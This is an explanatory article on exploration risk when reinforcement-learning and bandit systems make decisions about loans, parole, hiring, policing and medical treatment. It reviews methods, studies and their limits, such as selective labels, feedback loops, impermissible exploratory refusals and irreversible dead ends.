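# Exploration risk when reinforcement learning makes high-stakes decisions about people

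## What exploration is and how a decision system does it

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a system makes a series of decisions, receives a numerical score for each, and adjusts its later decisions to raise the total. Most other machine learning starts from examples labeled with the right answer, such as X-rays with a radiologist's diagnosis on each. A reinforcement-learning system observes only the outcome of the action it took, so taking an action may be the only way to find out how good it is. Exploration means choosing an action other than the one currently estimated to be best, in order to learn from its outcome. Choosing the action with the best current estimate is called exploitation.

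The idea came from medicine. *Bandits roaming Hilbert space* (2025) credits Thompson with publishing the first algorithm of this kind in 1933, and *Introduction to Multi-Armed Bandits* (2019) identifies the original application as the design of "ethical" medical trials, meant to yield useful data while harming patients as little as possible. The prominent modern applications are on the web, where systems choose headlines, adverts and search results. A visitor who is shown the second-best headline as an experiment loses very little, but people can lose much more when the experiment involves a loan, a detention or a drug dose. In *Beyond Ads*, Henderson, Anderson and colleagues (2021) coined the term "advertisement fallacy" for the habit of applying methods that worked for online adverts to government decisions unchanged.

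### A lender that learns from repayments

For example, a lender might handle loan applications one at a time. The lender's system has some data on each applicant (income, debts, past repayments), which researchers call the context. It then takes one of two actions, approve or refuse. If it approves, it eventually records whether the borrower repaid and updates its model of who repays.

The reward is the score that the system has to maximise. Pacchiano, Singh and colleagues (2021), in *Neural Pseudo-Label Optimism for the Bank Loan Problem*, set it at +1 for a repaid loan, −1 for a default and 0 for a refusal. Approving an applicant who would repay with probability p therefore earns an average reward of p − (1 − p) = 2p − 1, so the lender does best to approve whenever p is above 50%. Real lenders usually lose far more on a default than they earn on a repaid loan. Kiatsupaibul, Chansiripas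 and colleagues (2022), in *Reinforcement Learning in Credit Scoring and Underwriting*, used a gain of 0.2 and a loss of 0.8, which raises the break-even repayment probability to 80%. The logic is the same in both cases, but the arithmetic is easier when the gain and loss are equal.

The lender does not know p, so it estimates p from a model of the loans made so far. A policy is a rule that assigns each case an action, or a probability for each action. The probability that the policy chooses a given action in a given case is that action's propensity. A greedy policy always takes the action currently estimated to be best, so here it approves when the estimate is above one half and refuses otherwise. Kiatsupaibul and colleagues argue that ordinary credit scoring already amounts to a greedy policy, because the lender refits its model as repayments and defaults come in, lends to the applicants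 with the best scores, and never makes a loan to learn something.

Researchers call this kind of problem a contextual bandit. A "one-armed bandit" is a slot machine, and in the original puzzle a gambler faces a row of them with unknown payouts. "Contextual" means that the player sees some information about the case before choosing. The system observes only the outcome of the action it chose. This is a bigger problem for a lender than for a gambler, because refusing a loan produces no repayment record at all. *Unbiased Decisions Reduce Regret* (2023) discusses this gap under the name "selective labels".

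A bandit model assumes that what the lender does to one applicant doesn't affect the next. Full reinforcement learning drops that assumption. A borrower who defaults comes back in two years with a worse credit file, and an applicant whom the bank turned away may come back with an expensive loan from somewhere else. Because actions change later states, the system has to maximise the sum of rewards over time, often with a discount factor γ between 0 and 1 that gives later rewards less weight. *Reinforcement Learning in the Real World* (Gazi, Guo and colleagues, 2026) treats the contextual bandit as the special case in which the horizon is a single step. Henderson and colleagues illustrate the difference with a city that looks after its buildings. Choosing which ones to inspect this year is a bandit problem, while drawing up a maintenance schedule calls for full reinforcement learning, because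 this year's repair alters next year's condition. Some researchers use the name "reinforcement learning" only for problems in which actions affect later states. *Fairness under uncertainty in sequential decisions* (Lee, Padh and colleagues, 2026) uses it for bandits too, as standard textbooks do, and this wider usage is more convenient for discussing loans.

The usual measure of how well a system learns is regret, the reward lost, summed over decisions, compared with always taking the action that is in fact best:

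$$\text{Regret}(T) = \mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{t=1}^{T} r_t(a_t^{*})\right] - \mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{t=1}^{T} r_t(a_t)\right]$$

Here T is the number of decisions, a_t is the action taken at decision t, a_t* is the best action, and r_t is the reward. If the lender refuses someone whose true repayment probability is 0.7, it gives up an expected reward of 2 × 0.7 − 1 = 0.4, so regret rises by 0.4. Approving someone whose probability is 0.3 raises regret by the same amount. Approving someone at 0.7 who then defaults adds no regret, because approval still had the higher expected reward.

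Gazi and colleagues point out that nobody can observe true regret in a live deployment, because computing it requires knowing the best policy in advance. It is used in proofs and simulations instead. The formula also measures reward to the lender, so it counts the refusal of a creditworthy applicant as lost profit, whatever the refusal did to the applicant.

### Three ways to explore

*Introduction to Multi-Armed Bandits* asks how a system that always chooses the first option would know whether the second is better. The literature describes many ways to find out, and three of them represent most of the approaches.

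Epsilon-greedy is the crudest method. For each application, the system follows the greedy policy with probability 1 − ε and picks an action at random with probability ε. If ε is 0.1 and the only actions are to approve or refuse, the system chooses at random in one case in ten. Half of those choices match its estimate anyway, so one decision in twenty goes against it. Each of these is an exploratory decision, meaning a decision about one person that the system made in order to learn and would not have made on its current estimate. An applicant with an estimated repayment probability of 0.95 runs the same 5% risk of a random refusal as someone at 0.51, just over the approval threshold.

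If ε stays constant, the hundred-thousandth applicant is as likely to get a random decision as the first. *Online Learning* (2018) notes that regret then grows in proportion to the number of decisions. The usual fix is to shrink ε over time. For the plain bandit, which uses no applicant data, one schedule sets ε at decision t to cK/(d²t), capped at 1. Here K is the number of actions, c is a constant, and d is no larger than the gap in average reward between the best action and the runner-up. With K = 2, d = 0.5 and c = 5, the decisions for the first 40 applicants are all random, and ε falls to 1% by the 4,000th. Under a suitable schedule of this kind, regret grows only with the logarithm of the number of decisions.

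Thompson sampling, introduced in 1933, explores most where the records are thin. The system keeps a range of models that fit the data, each weighted by its plausibility. It draws one at random according to the weights and acts as though that model were true. For example, a lender might approve applicants when the drawn model puts their repayment probability above 0.5. Two applicants both have an estimated probability of 0.45. The first resembles hardly anyone in the records, so the models' estimates for her vary widely, and perhaps 30% of the weight lies on models that put her above 0.5. She gets the loan with a propensity of 0.3. The second resembles thousands of past borrowers, so the estimates for him are nearly all close to 0.45, and his propensity may be 0.01. The system can also refuse someone with an estimate of 0.55 if the drawn model puts them below 0.5. In the version that Kiatsupaibul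 and colleagues built, a single draw scored all the applicants in a round, so a model that was unusually favorable or unfavorable to one group of borrowers affected every applicant from that group.

The third method, upper confidence bounds, follows a principle called optimism in the face of uncertainty. *Regret Analysis of Stochastic and Nonstochastic Multi-armed Bandit Problems* (2012) describes how it works. The system considers all the states of the world that are consistent with the data so far, finds the most favourable one, and acts as if it were true. Uncertainty therefore counts in an action's favour. For loans, Lee and colleagues write the rule as "approve if p̂ + Δ exceeds the threshold", where p̂ is the estimated repayment probability and Δ is the margin of error around it (in their experiments, half the width of a 95% confidence interval). With the threshold at 0.5, an applicant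 at 0.45 ± 0.10 gets the loan because the sum is 0.55, while an applicant at 0.45 ± 0.02 doesn't because the sum is only 0.47. As repayments from similar borrowers come in, the margin shrinks and the extra approvals stop, unless the estimate itself has risen.

In the loan problem, this method explores only by turning refusals into approvals, because the lender knows that refusing earns exactly zero. A limited budget changes this, because approving one person out of optimism then takes a loan away from someone with a higher estimated reward. In one simulation by Kiatsupaibul and colleagues, for example, the lender had a hundred applicants and ten loans per round.

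Neural networks do not come with a margin of error, so Pacchiano and colleagues devised a method that works without one. It adds the new applicant to the training data with an invented label, "repaid", retrains the network, and approves the applicant if the retrained network predicts repayment. The invented label can change the prediction when the data contain few similar applicants, but not when they contain many who defaulted. On benchmark data, the method was three to five times as likely to overturn a refusal when the case deserved approval as when it did not. A lender using it would still make some loans to people who will default.

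### Exploration without a coin toss

The upper-confidence rule explores without using chance. Given the same applicant and the same records, it always returns the same decision. It gave the applicant at 0.45 ± 0.10 a loan that the plain estimate counted against, and the lender gained information from it. A system can also use chance without deliberately exploring. The greedy lender in the simulations by Kiatsupaibul and colleagues breaks ties between equal scores at random, but not to gain information.

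Even careful work confuses exploration with randomness. Lee and colleagues write that reinforcement learning works through exploration, "necessarily introducing randomness into decisions", but the p̂ + Δ rule they give later in the same paper explores without randomness. The method they go on to test does add a lottery among applicants whose confidence interval includes the threshold. The difference matters in practice because a rule against deciding people's cases by lot would still allow optimistic exploration.

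Randomised choices let a learner evaluate new policies later, as *A Contextual Bandit Bake-off* (2018) mentions, and designers often want them for this reason. Suppose a lender's system approved a certain kind of applicant with a propensity of 0.05 and logged that figure. An analyst can then count each of those approvals twenty times to estimate what would have happened if the lender had approved every such applicant. A policy without randomness has only propensities of 0 and 1, and no weighting can recover the outcome of an action whose propensity was 0.

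Exploration doesn't always improve results, even by the lender's own measure. Kiatsupaibul and colleagues ran fifty simulations of each of several lending markets, with default rates of around 27%. Thompson sampling ended with lower regret than the greedy policy when there were four groups of borrowers, each group's repayment pattern revealed nothing about the others', and the lender's model had the right mathematical form. In that case, the greedy policy settled too early on one group. With a single group and a fresh pool of applicants each round, the greedy policy did better because the new applicants supplied enough variety. It also did better when the simulated borrowers followed a pattern too complicated for the lender's model. Exploration is worthwhile only if the model can use the information it produces, and a lender may not know beforehand whether its model can.

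### In a simulator, from records, or on people

Those borrowers were all imaginary, so no real applicant suffered from a bad draw. Reinforcement learning owes much of its fame to systems that explored harmlessly like this. Gazi and colleagues cite one that beat champion human players at the racing game *Gran Turismo*. It trained entirely in simulation, where a crash harms no one, and its developers then deployed the finished policy with learning switched off. That works because the simulator accurately reproduces the task. Nobody has a comparably accurate simulator of borrowers or patients. Researchers can use invented applicants to help compare algorithms, but not to find out who will repay.

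Offline learning means learning a policy from records of past decisions, with no new trial decisions. A lender that fits a model to ten years of loan files learns offline, and no applicant gets a different answer to improve the files. But the records may come from exploration that an earlier group of people underwent. Gazi and colleagues describe a cycle in which a system learns during deployment, analysts study the resulting data offline, and a revised system is then used with new people.

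The remaining case is a system that keeps learning while its decisions take effect. Even such a system need not explore, as the greedy lender shows, but many deployed systems do. Adaptive clinical trials change the probability of assigning each treatment as results arrive, usually with one assignment per patient. HeartSteps, a phone-based programme that Gazi and colleagues use as their case study, repeatedly decides whether to send the same person a suggestion to go for a walk. It has been deployed four times, twice with adults who had stage 1 hypertension. A mistimed suggestion does little harm, but Gazi and colleagues warn that exploration on people can harm them, burden them or drive them away. They add that algorithms with good long-run guarantees on regret may still perform very poorly early on, when data are scarce, which means worse decisions for the people who come first.

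In *A Tutorial on Thompson Sampling*, Russo, Van Roy and colleagues (2017) describe the problem as balancing the use of what one knows against investing in new information. In a simulator, exploration uses computing time. When a lender explores on its applicants, the lender benefits from what it learns, but an applicant may lose a mortgage. Lee and colleagues defend exploration, partly because it can open credit to people who are underrepresented in the records, but concede that it carries some probability of crossing a legal, ethical or moral boundary. Their example is refusing an applicant whom the model expects to repay. This raises the question of whether a system may give someone a decision that it estimates to be worse in order to learn from the result.

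## What is lost when a system never explores

The problem of selective labels (a "label" is, in machine learning, a recorded outcome) also arises outside lending. A court that keeps a defendant in jail never learns whether he would have committed another crime, and an employer who discards a CV never learns how the applicant would have done at interview. *Fair Decisions Despite Imperfect Predictions* (Kilbertus, Gomez-Rodriguez and colleagues, 2019) takes the term "selective labels" from a 2017 paper by Lakkaraju and colleagues.

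A lender only learns whether applicants repay if it approves them. If it approves too many people, it finds out when they default, and retraining on the new records will correct the mistake. But if it refuses too many, it notices nothing wrong, because its borrowers repay and its model looks accurate. Retraining may leave this mistake in place indefinitely, which is the strongest argument for exploring.

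### A mistake that leaves no trace

Kilbertus and colleagues turned the argument into a theorem. They measure a policy π by its average profit per applicant:

$$u(\pi)=\mathbb{E}\big[\pi(D=1\mid x)\,\big(P(Y=1\mid x)-c\big)\big]$$

Here x is the applicant's data, D = 1 means approval, Y = 1 means repayment, and c is the repayment probability at which the lender breaks even. A repaid loan earns 1 − c, a default loses c and a refusal earns nothing. (The full version subtracts a penalty, weighted by a number λ, when two groups have different approval rates. With λ = 0 only profit counts.)

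The lender doesn't see the whole population. If its first policy is π₀, its records follow the distribution

$$P_{\pi_0}(x,y)\;\propto\;P(y\mid x)\,\pi_0(D=1\mid x)\,P(x)$$

so an applicant whose propensity for approval is zero has no weight in the data at all.

Proposition 1 concerns a set V of applicants who make up some positive share of the population and satisfy two conditions:

$$P(Y=1\mid V)\ge c \qquad\text{and}\qquad P_{\pi_0}(Y=1\mid V)<c$$

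The first condition means that lending to V is worthwhile. The second is awkward if taken literally, because a group with no loans has no repayment rate in the records, but in the proof it means that π₀ approves nobody in V. Then at least one of the models that score best on the lender's own records leads to a policy that is worse, in the whole population, than the best available. This is because, if no member of V is in the data, approving or refusing V makes no difference to a model's score, so one of the top-scoring models refuses all of V. The lender could end up with that model, or with one that extrapolates from other applicants and happens to be right about V.

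Suppose that 1,000 people apply each month and that the lender breaks even at a repayment rate of c = 0.7. Of the applicants, 800 are salaried, with a true repayment rate of 85%, and 200 are self-employed, with a true rate of 80%. The lender's first model predicts that only 60% of the self-employed will repay, so the lender refuses them all. After a month it has 800 loans on file, of which 680 were repaid, and a profit of 680 × 0.3 − 120 × 0.7 = 120 units. When the lender retrains on this file, models that predict 60% and 80% for the self-employed both score 120, because the file contains no self-employed borrowers. It will still contain none after ten years and 96,000 loans. On real applicants, the second model would earn another 160 × 0.3 − 40 × 0.7 = 20 units a month. The lender forgoes that profit, and every month 160 people who would have repaid go without a loan.

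The lender could settle the matter by approving a random 5% of self-employed applicants, or ten a month. After ten months it would have made about a hundred such loans, with about 80 repaid. The 95% confidence interval for the repayment rate would run from roughly 72% to 88%, just above the break-even rate. If the original guess of 60% had been right, those hundred loans would have lost 10 units in total, half of what the lender was forgoing every month.

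Frequent retraining doesn't necessarily help. Kilbertus and colleagues call an update non-exploring if the new policy approves nobody whom the old one refused. (Their formula reverses the set inclusion, but the proof works only with the definition in words.) Suppose the first policy is stricter than the best one, and each update t is non-exploring with probability at least 1 − δₜ. Then the probability that the lender misses the best policy is more than 1 minus the sum of the δₜ. For 100 updates with δₜ = 0.001, that probability is at least 90%. Some standard methods, such as gradient-boosted trees, change their decisions only in response to errors in the training data, so they change nothing if every approved borrower repaid.

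An illustration with FICO credit scores, the usual American measure of creditworthiness, shows how much the initial cut-off matters. A hypothetical bank draws 10,000 applicants, 80% of them white and 20% black, and at first lends only to those above a cut-off score. It then fits a model to the repayments and approves anyone whose predicted chance of repaying is above 70%. When the initial cut-off is 650 or higher, the later decisions are essentially useless however much data the bank collects. Lower cut-offs can lead to nearly optimal decisions.

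Kilbertus and colleagues nonetheless argue that no cut-off is low enough, because any hard threshold excludes somebody. Their argument goes further than their proposition, which requires that some of the excluded people are worth lending to. A bank that starts by approving nearly everyone and tightens up later may miss nothing, although it loses money on defaults while it learns. Greedy lending can also work when the applicants are varied enough, as in some of the simulations by Kiatsupaibul and colleagues.

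### Giving every applicant some chance

The remedy is to keep every propensity above zero, so that every kind of applicant found in the population has some chance of approval. Kilbertus and colleagues call such a policy "exploring". Deciding every case by a coin toss would qualify, but they reject that as too costly and, for defendants, unethical. A much smaller chance is enough in theory, and the policy need not be random. A lender could approve every hundredth applicant regardless of their predicted risk.

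The lender can use data from any exploring policy to get as close as it likes to the best policy, provided it corrects for its propensities by counting rare approvals more heavily. The proof uses a series of policies that approve everyone the best policy would approve, and everyone else with probability 1/n, with n growing. The best policy doesn't explore, so a lender that explores forever at a fixed rate keeps losing money on loans made to gather information it no longer needs. Very small propensities also make the estimates noisy, because a loan made with a propensity of 0.001 counts a thousand times and a single default can swing the result.

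The simplest version is the logistic policy, which turns a score s, a weighted sum of the applicant's data, into a propensity of 1/(1 + e⁻ˢ). An applicant with a score of 2 gets a loan 88% of the time. The other 12% of the time the lender turns away someone whom its own model favours, which seemed to Kilbertus and colleagues wasteful for the bank and contestable for the applicant. They therefore also tested a semi-logistic policy:

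$$\tilde\pi(D=1\mid x)=\begin{cases}1 & \text{if } s\ge 0\\[2pt] \dfrac{1}{1+e^{-s}} & \text{if } s<0\end{cases}$$

Everyone with a score of zero or more gets the loan. Applicants below zero enter a lottery, with a 27% chance of approval at a score of −1 and a 5% chance at −3. The lottery can only turn a refusal into an approval, so no applicant gets a worse decision than they would from the same model without it. Approval may not benefit everyone who wins the lottery, though, since some of them will default.

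Even so, Kilbertus and colleagues warn that "not all exploring policies may be (equally) acceptable to society", and that criminal justice in particular needs a wider discussion about the ethics of leaving decisions to chance. If a parole board used a semi-logistic policy, the extra approvals would be extra releases, and people other than those released would bear part of the risk.

### How long exploration took to pay

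The experiments compared exploring policies with a deterministic rule that approves anyone above a predicted threshold. Each ran for 200 rounds, and the reported results are medians over 30 runs.

In the first synthetic market, repayment rose steadily with a single score. The deterministic rule got stuck at the wrong cut-off because its model fitted the high scorers well and never received data on the rest. The exploring policies found the right cut-off. In the second market, two ranges of scores deserved approval, separated by a range that did not. The deterministic rule settled at a score of about 5 and ignored the lower range, while the exploring policies reached the best single cut-off their type of model could express. In the first market, the approval gap between groups was no wider under the exploring policies than under the optimal one, but in the second, the higher profit came with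 a wider gap.

The real data came from COMPAS, a tool that scores offenders' risk of reoffending, and covered people screened in Broward County, Florida, in 2013 and 2014. The simulated decision was whether to grant parole, and the recorded outcome was rearrest within two years. The deterministic rule began slightly ahead, but the exploring policies led in total gains minus losses after round 100. They also had smaller gaps in release rates between white and other offenders throughout. Lee and colleagues, citing the same experiment, say the exploring policies took the lead at round 50.

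Either figure makes the wait sound shorter than it was, because each round contained 4,096 decisions, drawn with replacement from the same data set. Round 100 came after about 410,000 simulated decisions. Few courts will ever make that many parole decisions under one policy, let alone while the population stays the same. A different learning method might need far fewer decisions, since Kilbertus and colleagues chose a simple one for ease of comparison. They also treated the COMPAS records as the full truth, although those records probably have selective labels of their own. They acknowledge that only deployment would reveal the real distribution. The experiment is good evidence that the gains from exploration can eventually exceed its losses, but it is a poor guide to how soon that would happen in a real court.

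### Interviewing unfamiliar applicants

*Hiring as Exploration* (Li, Raymond and Bergman, 2024) tests this on a larger set of real cases, using 88,666 job applications that a Fortune 500 company received between January 2016 and April 2019 for posts in fields such as consulting and data science. Recruiters rejected 95% of applicants on their CVs, and only a tenth of the interviews led to a hire. The researchers examined whom an algorithm would have interviewed instead.

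It compared two algorithms, both trained on the applicants whom the company interviewed in 2016 and 2017. The greedy one ranks people by their estimated chance of being hired if interviewed. The exploring one uses an upper confidence bound:

$$\text{score}=\hat{E}[Y\mid x]+1.96\,B(x)$$

The bonus B(x) is larger when an applicant's data differ more from the data already in the training set. Each algorithm then processed the 39,947 applications from 2018 and 2019 in rounds of 100, selecting as many people as the recruiters had and adding new outcomes to its data as it went.

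| Who chose the interviewees | Black and Hispanic share of interviewees | Women's share of interviewees | Interviewees hired |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human recruiters | 9.4% | 34% | 10% |
| Greedy algorithm | 4.2% | 41% | 32% (estimated) |
| Exploring algorithm | 24.3% | 38% | 27% (estimated) |

Black and Hispanic people made up about 13% of the applicants in that period. The greedy algorithm cut their share of interviews by more than half, and the exploring one raised it well above their share of applications. Both produced far more hires per interview than the recruiters, but over these 16 months the exploring algorithm produced about five fewer hires per hundred interviews than the greedy one. The study therefore supports exploration as a way to widen access without falling below the recruiters' results, but it doesn't show that exploration improves selection in the period a company is likely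 to care about. Li and colleagues note that the bonuses fade as data accumulate, and that gains in diversity which depend on them will not last if the newly favoured applicants turn out to be weaker.

The study's algorithms did not decide who got an interview, so selective labels complicate its results too. When an algorithm picked someone whom the recruiters had rejected, there was no outcome to check. Li and colleagues estimated the missing hiring rates by giving more weight to similar applicants who did have interviews. The missing outcomes also slowed the exploring algorithm's learning. In their example, it selects 50 theatre majors to interview, but the company interviewed only five. The algorithm learns from only those five, so its estimates stay uncertain for longer than a live system's would. If those five were better than their CVs suggested, it also overestimates the other 45.

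The company assigned applicants to CV screeners at random, which made a check possible. A screener at the 75th percentile of leniency passed 50% more applicants than one at the 25th. This amounted to unplanned exploration, because similar applicants got different decisions by chance. Applicants who got past strict screeners did no better at interview than those who got past lenient ones, which suggests that the screeners were not picking up hidden quality. Among borderline applicants, those with high exploring scores were more likely to be hired and also more likely to be Black or Hispanic. "Quality" throughout means that the company made an offer and the applicant accepted it, so the measure includes any bias in the interviews.

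### Patrols that follow their own records

Police departments have a similar problem, because officers discover crimes in the neighbourhoods they patrol. A system that sends patrols wherever it has records of crime will generate more records there. *Runaway Feedback Loops in Predictive Policing* (Ensign, Friedler and colleagues, 2017) models this with an urn of coloured balls. The model has one officer and two areas, A and B, each with its own colour. Every day the system draws a ball, sends the officer to the matching area and puts the ball back. If the officer discovers a crime, the system adds another ball of that colour.

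Suppose a visit to area A turns up a crime 10% of the time and a visit to area B 11% of the time. A fair allocation, on the paper's definition, would send 52.4% of patrols to B, matching its share of crime. The urn instead ends up sending all patrols to B, with probability 1. The imbalance grows because patrols follow the records. If patrols start out evenly split, 52.4% of new records come from B. B then gets 52.4% of the visits and produces 54.8% of the next records, because it now has both more crime per visit and more visits. When the two areas have identical crime rates, the urn settles on a random split that depends on the balls it started with, rather than an even one.

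The simulations used drug-crime data from Oakland, California. The two areas with the most recorded incidents started with 609 and 379 balls. Based on estimated drug use, the first should have received 56.7% of patrols, but it ended up with 100%. Adding crimes that residents had reported, which don't depend on patrols, reduced the error but didn't eliminate it. Ensign and colleagues also ran PredPol, a commercial system used in Los Angeles, through 300 simulated years. Its allocations varied widely from run to run and didn't settle at the correct rates.

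The urn does explore, since it picks an area at random every day and each area always has some chance of a visit. It fails because it counts every discovered crime equally, however likely the visit was. The remedy is to discard records in proportion to patrols. If officers go to an area 90% of the time, the system drops 90% of the crimes they discover there. With that filter, the urn converged to the right split, and PredPol's predictions fluctuated around it. The filter is related to the propensity weighting that Kilbertus and colleagues use, and randomised decisions help only if the system also records the probability of each decision and corrects for it. The model assumes that officers discover crime at its true rate in both areas. Ensign and colleagues doubt this assumption and say that their remedy may fail without it.

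### A lending simulation with a doubtful formula

The most recent of these studies, by Lee and colleagues, appears to provide direct evidence that exploration makes lending fairer at little cost. It simulates 20,000 loan applicants from a majority and a minority group. The amount of bias in the applicants' circumstances and in the records about them can be adjusted. The simulation runs for ten quarters according to the main text, but the appendix lists eight rounds.

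It compares five methods. The baseline lender retrains its model each quarter and never explores on purpose. Three methods set aside a small part of each quarter's loans for applicants in an uncertain middle range. One chooses these applicants at random, one gives more weight to likely repayers, and one chooses only from people whose confidence interval includes the approval threshold. The fifth trains its model without exploring, using "counterfactual utility", which is the profit on actual loans plus an estimate of what the refused ones would have brought.

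With moderate bias in the repayment records, the fifth method narrowed the gaps between groups by far the most, and the other four performed much alike. The main result therefore came from the only new method that doesn't explore. The results in the appendix are slightly more favourable to exploration. The version weighted towards likely repayers made the most profit in nearly every condition, and two of the exploring versions had smaller and less variable gaps in approval rates than the baseline. But counterfactual utility was consistently the least profitable method in the appendix, whereas according to the main text its fairness reduced profit little or not at all.

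A further doubt is that the paper's definition of utility and its training objective treat refused applicants in opposite ways. Let g be the gain on a repaid loan and l the loss on a default. For a refused applicant, the definition counts (1 − y)g − yl, where y is 1 if the person would have repaid. This rewards refusing a future defaulter and penalizes refusing a good borrower. The training objective instead counts pg − (1 − p)l, where p is the predicted probability of repayment, so it rewards refusing people who are likely to repay.

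If g = l = 1 and an applicant has p = 0.8, approval is worth 0.8 − 0.2 = 0.6. By the definition, refusal is worth 0.2 − 0.8 = −0.6, so the lender should approve. By the printed objective, refusal is also worth 0.6. If the predictions are accurate, approval and refusal have equal value for every applicant, so the objective gives no reason to choose between them. Training can still raise the objective by raising p for refused applicants, whether or not they would repay, and these inflated predictions alone might narrow the gap between groups. The swap may be a misprint, but if the simulation ran on the printed version, its main result is suspect.

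The definition sets the wrong threshold for approval when gains and losses differ. If the lender gains 0.2 from a repaid loan and loses 0.8 from a default, the definition favours approving anyone with more than a 50% chance of repaying, although the lender loses money on average on anyone below 80%. This happens because it counts refusing a defaulter as a gain, and refusing a good borrower as a loss as large as a default.

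The design also leaves little to learn from exploration, because all five methods start with a quarter of data that includes the outcome for every applicant, even those the lender would have refused. A real bank could get such data only by lending to every applicant for three months. The COMPAS policies of Kilbertus and colleagues also started with complete outcomes, for 500 cases.

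## How exploration produces an impermissible decision

Lee and colleagues also argue that reinforcement learning can raise worse discrimination problems than machine learning from labeled examples, because a system that explores makes partly random decisions. Random decisions carry some probability of "overstepping a legal, ethical or moral boundary". Technical limits and human reviewers can lower that probability but may not eliminate it.

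A decision is impermissible if a law or an accepted ethical rule forbids it for the person it affects, regardless of what anyone learns from it. A guardrail is any technical limit or human procedure meant to stop such decisions before they take effect. The residual risk is the probability that an impermissible decision gets through all the guardrails.

In Lee and colleagues' example, a lender refuses someone its own model expects to repay. They cite no law against this, and lenders also turn down good applicants for ordinary reasons, such as having no more money to lend. The objection applies when the lender has the money, expects repayment, and refuses only because its learning method sometimes picks the other action, a reason unrelated to the applicant.

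Lee and colleagues are most concerned about three contexts: high-impact decisions, decisions where individual fairness is crucial, and processes that make few decisions in a limited time. Individual fairness means that similar people get similar treatment, but a system that explores may give different answers to two applicants with identical files. A short programme with few decisions may end before exploration improves them, so the early applicants bear the losses and nobody benefits. Lee and colleagues warn that exploration may do too much harm or be illegal in criminal justice, employment and essential financial services.

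### Six hundred refusals a year

Suppose a lender receives 100,000 applications a year and its model favours approving 60,000 of them. It uses epsilon-greedy exploration with ε = 0.02, so it decides 2% of cases at random, with equal chances of approval and refusal. Every applicant then has a 1% chance of getting the opposite of the model's recommendation:

$$60{,}000\times 0.02\times\tfrac12=600 \text{ refusals}\qquad 40{,}000\times 0.02\times\tfrac12=400 \text{ approvals}$$

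Nobody can predict which people will lose their loans, but the yearly total, about 600 on average, will fall between about 550 and 650 in 19 years out of 20. At this scale, "some probability" of an impermissible decision means the lender is practically certain to make hundreds of them.

The lender might want to keep the yearly chance of even one such refusal below 5%. If q is the probability for each approvable applicant, and the decisions are independent, it needs

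$$1-(1-q)^{60{,}000}<0.05\quad\Longrightarrow\quad q<1-0.95^{1/60{,}000}\approx 8.5\times10^{-7}$$

or about 8.5 in ten million. This is roughly 11,700 times smaller than the 1% it started with. If ε stayed at 0.02, the guardrails could miss only one exploratory refusal in 11,700. Guardrails that stopped 99% of them would still let through six a year, and even a 99.9% success rate would leave a 45% chance of at least one.

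Lowering ε far enough would also meet the target, but the lender would then make about one exploratory approval every 29 years. A lender that explores equally in both directions therefore can't keep such refusals rare and still learn anything useful.

If Thompson sampling uses a single draw to score a whole round of applicants, the refusals cluster. More years would then pass without any refusals, even if the average number stayed the same.

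### Granting and withholding

An applicant who gets a surprising answer usually can't tell whether the system was exploring. Suppose the lender approves anyone with an estimated repayment probability above 0.5. Anna would repay with probability 0.8, but the model estimates 0.4 and the lender refuses her. This is a model error that a greedy policy would also make. Ben and Carla have equal scores and the lender has money for one more loan, so it draws lots and Ben loses. The lender's estimates didn't favour him over Carla. David, with an estimate of 0.45, gets a loan because the lender wants to know whether people like him repay. Ella, with an estimate of 0.9, gets no loan because the system chose at random.

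Only Ella's case matches the example that Lee and colleagues give. She can complain that the lender withheld a benefit that its own estimate supported. Randomness isn't what makes the refusal objectionable, since the draw between Ben and Carla was random too. A lender that refused every hundredth approvable applicant on a fixed schedule would also turn away the same number of people.

In lending, exploratory refusals don't serve their purpose, because the 600 refusals produce no repayment records. The lender also loses the 600 it would have gained by approving those people. The useful information comes from the 400 approvals. The lender can keep these and eliminate the exploratory refusals by using the semi-logistic policy, which approves everyone the model favours. The residual risk in Lee and colleagues' example then falls to zero without any human review. In their experiments, everyone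 selected for exploration gets a loan.

When the budget is fixed, exploratory approvals again require withholding loans from other applicants. If the lender can make exactly 60,000 loans, approving 400 people to explore means refusing 400 with higher estimates, though the lender can at least choose those nearest the threshold.

Outside lending, the force of the argument depends on which action produces an outcome to learn from.

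| Decision | Action that produces the outcome | What an exploratory decision does |
|---|---|---|
| Loan | Approval | Lends to someone the model would refuse |
| Parole | Release | Releases someone the model would keep in prison |
| Insurance fraud check | Investigation | Investigates a claim the model rates as honest |
| Choice between two drugs | Either prescription | Gives the drug the model ranks lower |

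Granting a benefit can also be impermissible. Kannan, Morgenstern and colleagues (2018) observe in *A Smoothed Analysis of the Greedy Algorithm* that society may not want to release an offender it estimates to be at high risk of violent crime. The offender would benefit, but might hurt a stranger. In the fraud case, the insurer can learn what its model misses only by investigating people it believes to be honest.

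When the choice is between two drugs, either prescription produces an outcome, and every exploratory prescription withholds the drug that the model prefers. The system can't use the lender's remedy of exploring only by giving people something better. Lee and colleagues' argument about withholding, which they make about lending, is therefore much stronger in medicine.

### Decisions that cannot be undone

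A refused borrower can usually apply again or go to another lender. But when a system makes a series of decisions about the same person, one exploratory action can lead to a state from which no later action can rescue them. Fatemi, Killian and colleagues (2021), in *Medical Dead-ends and Learning to Identify High-risk States and Treatments*, call a state a dead end if the bad outcome is certain whatever treatments follow. In intensive care, that outcome is death, which may come many steps after the patient enters the dead end. A system that looked only for immediate deaths would therefore miss the decision that led to the dead end.

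Fatemi and colleagues require that, if a treatment leads to a dead end or immediate death with probability at least λ, the policy choose it with probability at most 1 − λ. This limit is weak because it lets a policy choose a treatment with an 80% chance of either outcome up to 20% of the time. At that maximum, a single decision has at least a 0.2 × 0.8 = 16% chance of leading to a dead end or immediate death. The rule excludes a treatment entirely only when it is certain to lead to one of these outcomes.

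They applied their method to hospital records of patients with sepsis, because legal and ethical constraints rule out exploring treatments in most clinical settings. They estimated that 12% of the treatments given to terminally ill patients had reduced the chance of survival, some as early as 24 hours before death. Doctors chose these treatments, so patients may reach dead ends even when no machine is exploring. The estimate came from neural networks trained on limited records, and nobody could check it by trying other treatments on the same patients.

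Most proofs about exploration assume that the learner can recover from any state. Moldovan and Abbeel (2012), in *Safe Exploration in Markov Decision Processes*, explain that this assumption, called ergodicity, means some policy leads from any state to any other, or informally, that "any mistake can be forgiven eventually". Their counterexample is a robot helicopter learning to fly, which can't recover after a crash.

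Moldovan and Abbeel replace ergodicity with a weaker requirement. If someone stops the exploration at a random time, the system must be able to return to its starting state with probability at least δ. This deliberately allows a risk of up to 1 − δ that the system can't return. They accept this risk because most environments contain some very unlikely sequence of events that breaks the system, so requiring certainty would be too restrictive.

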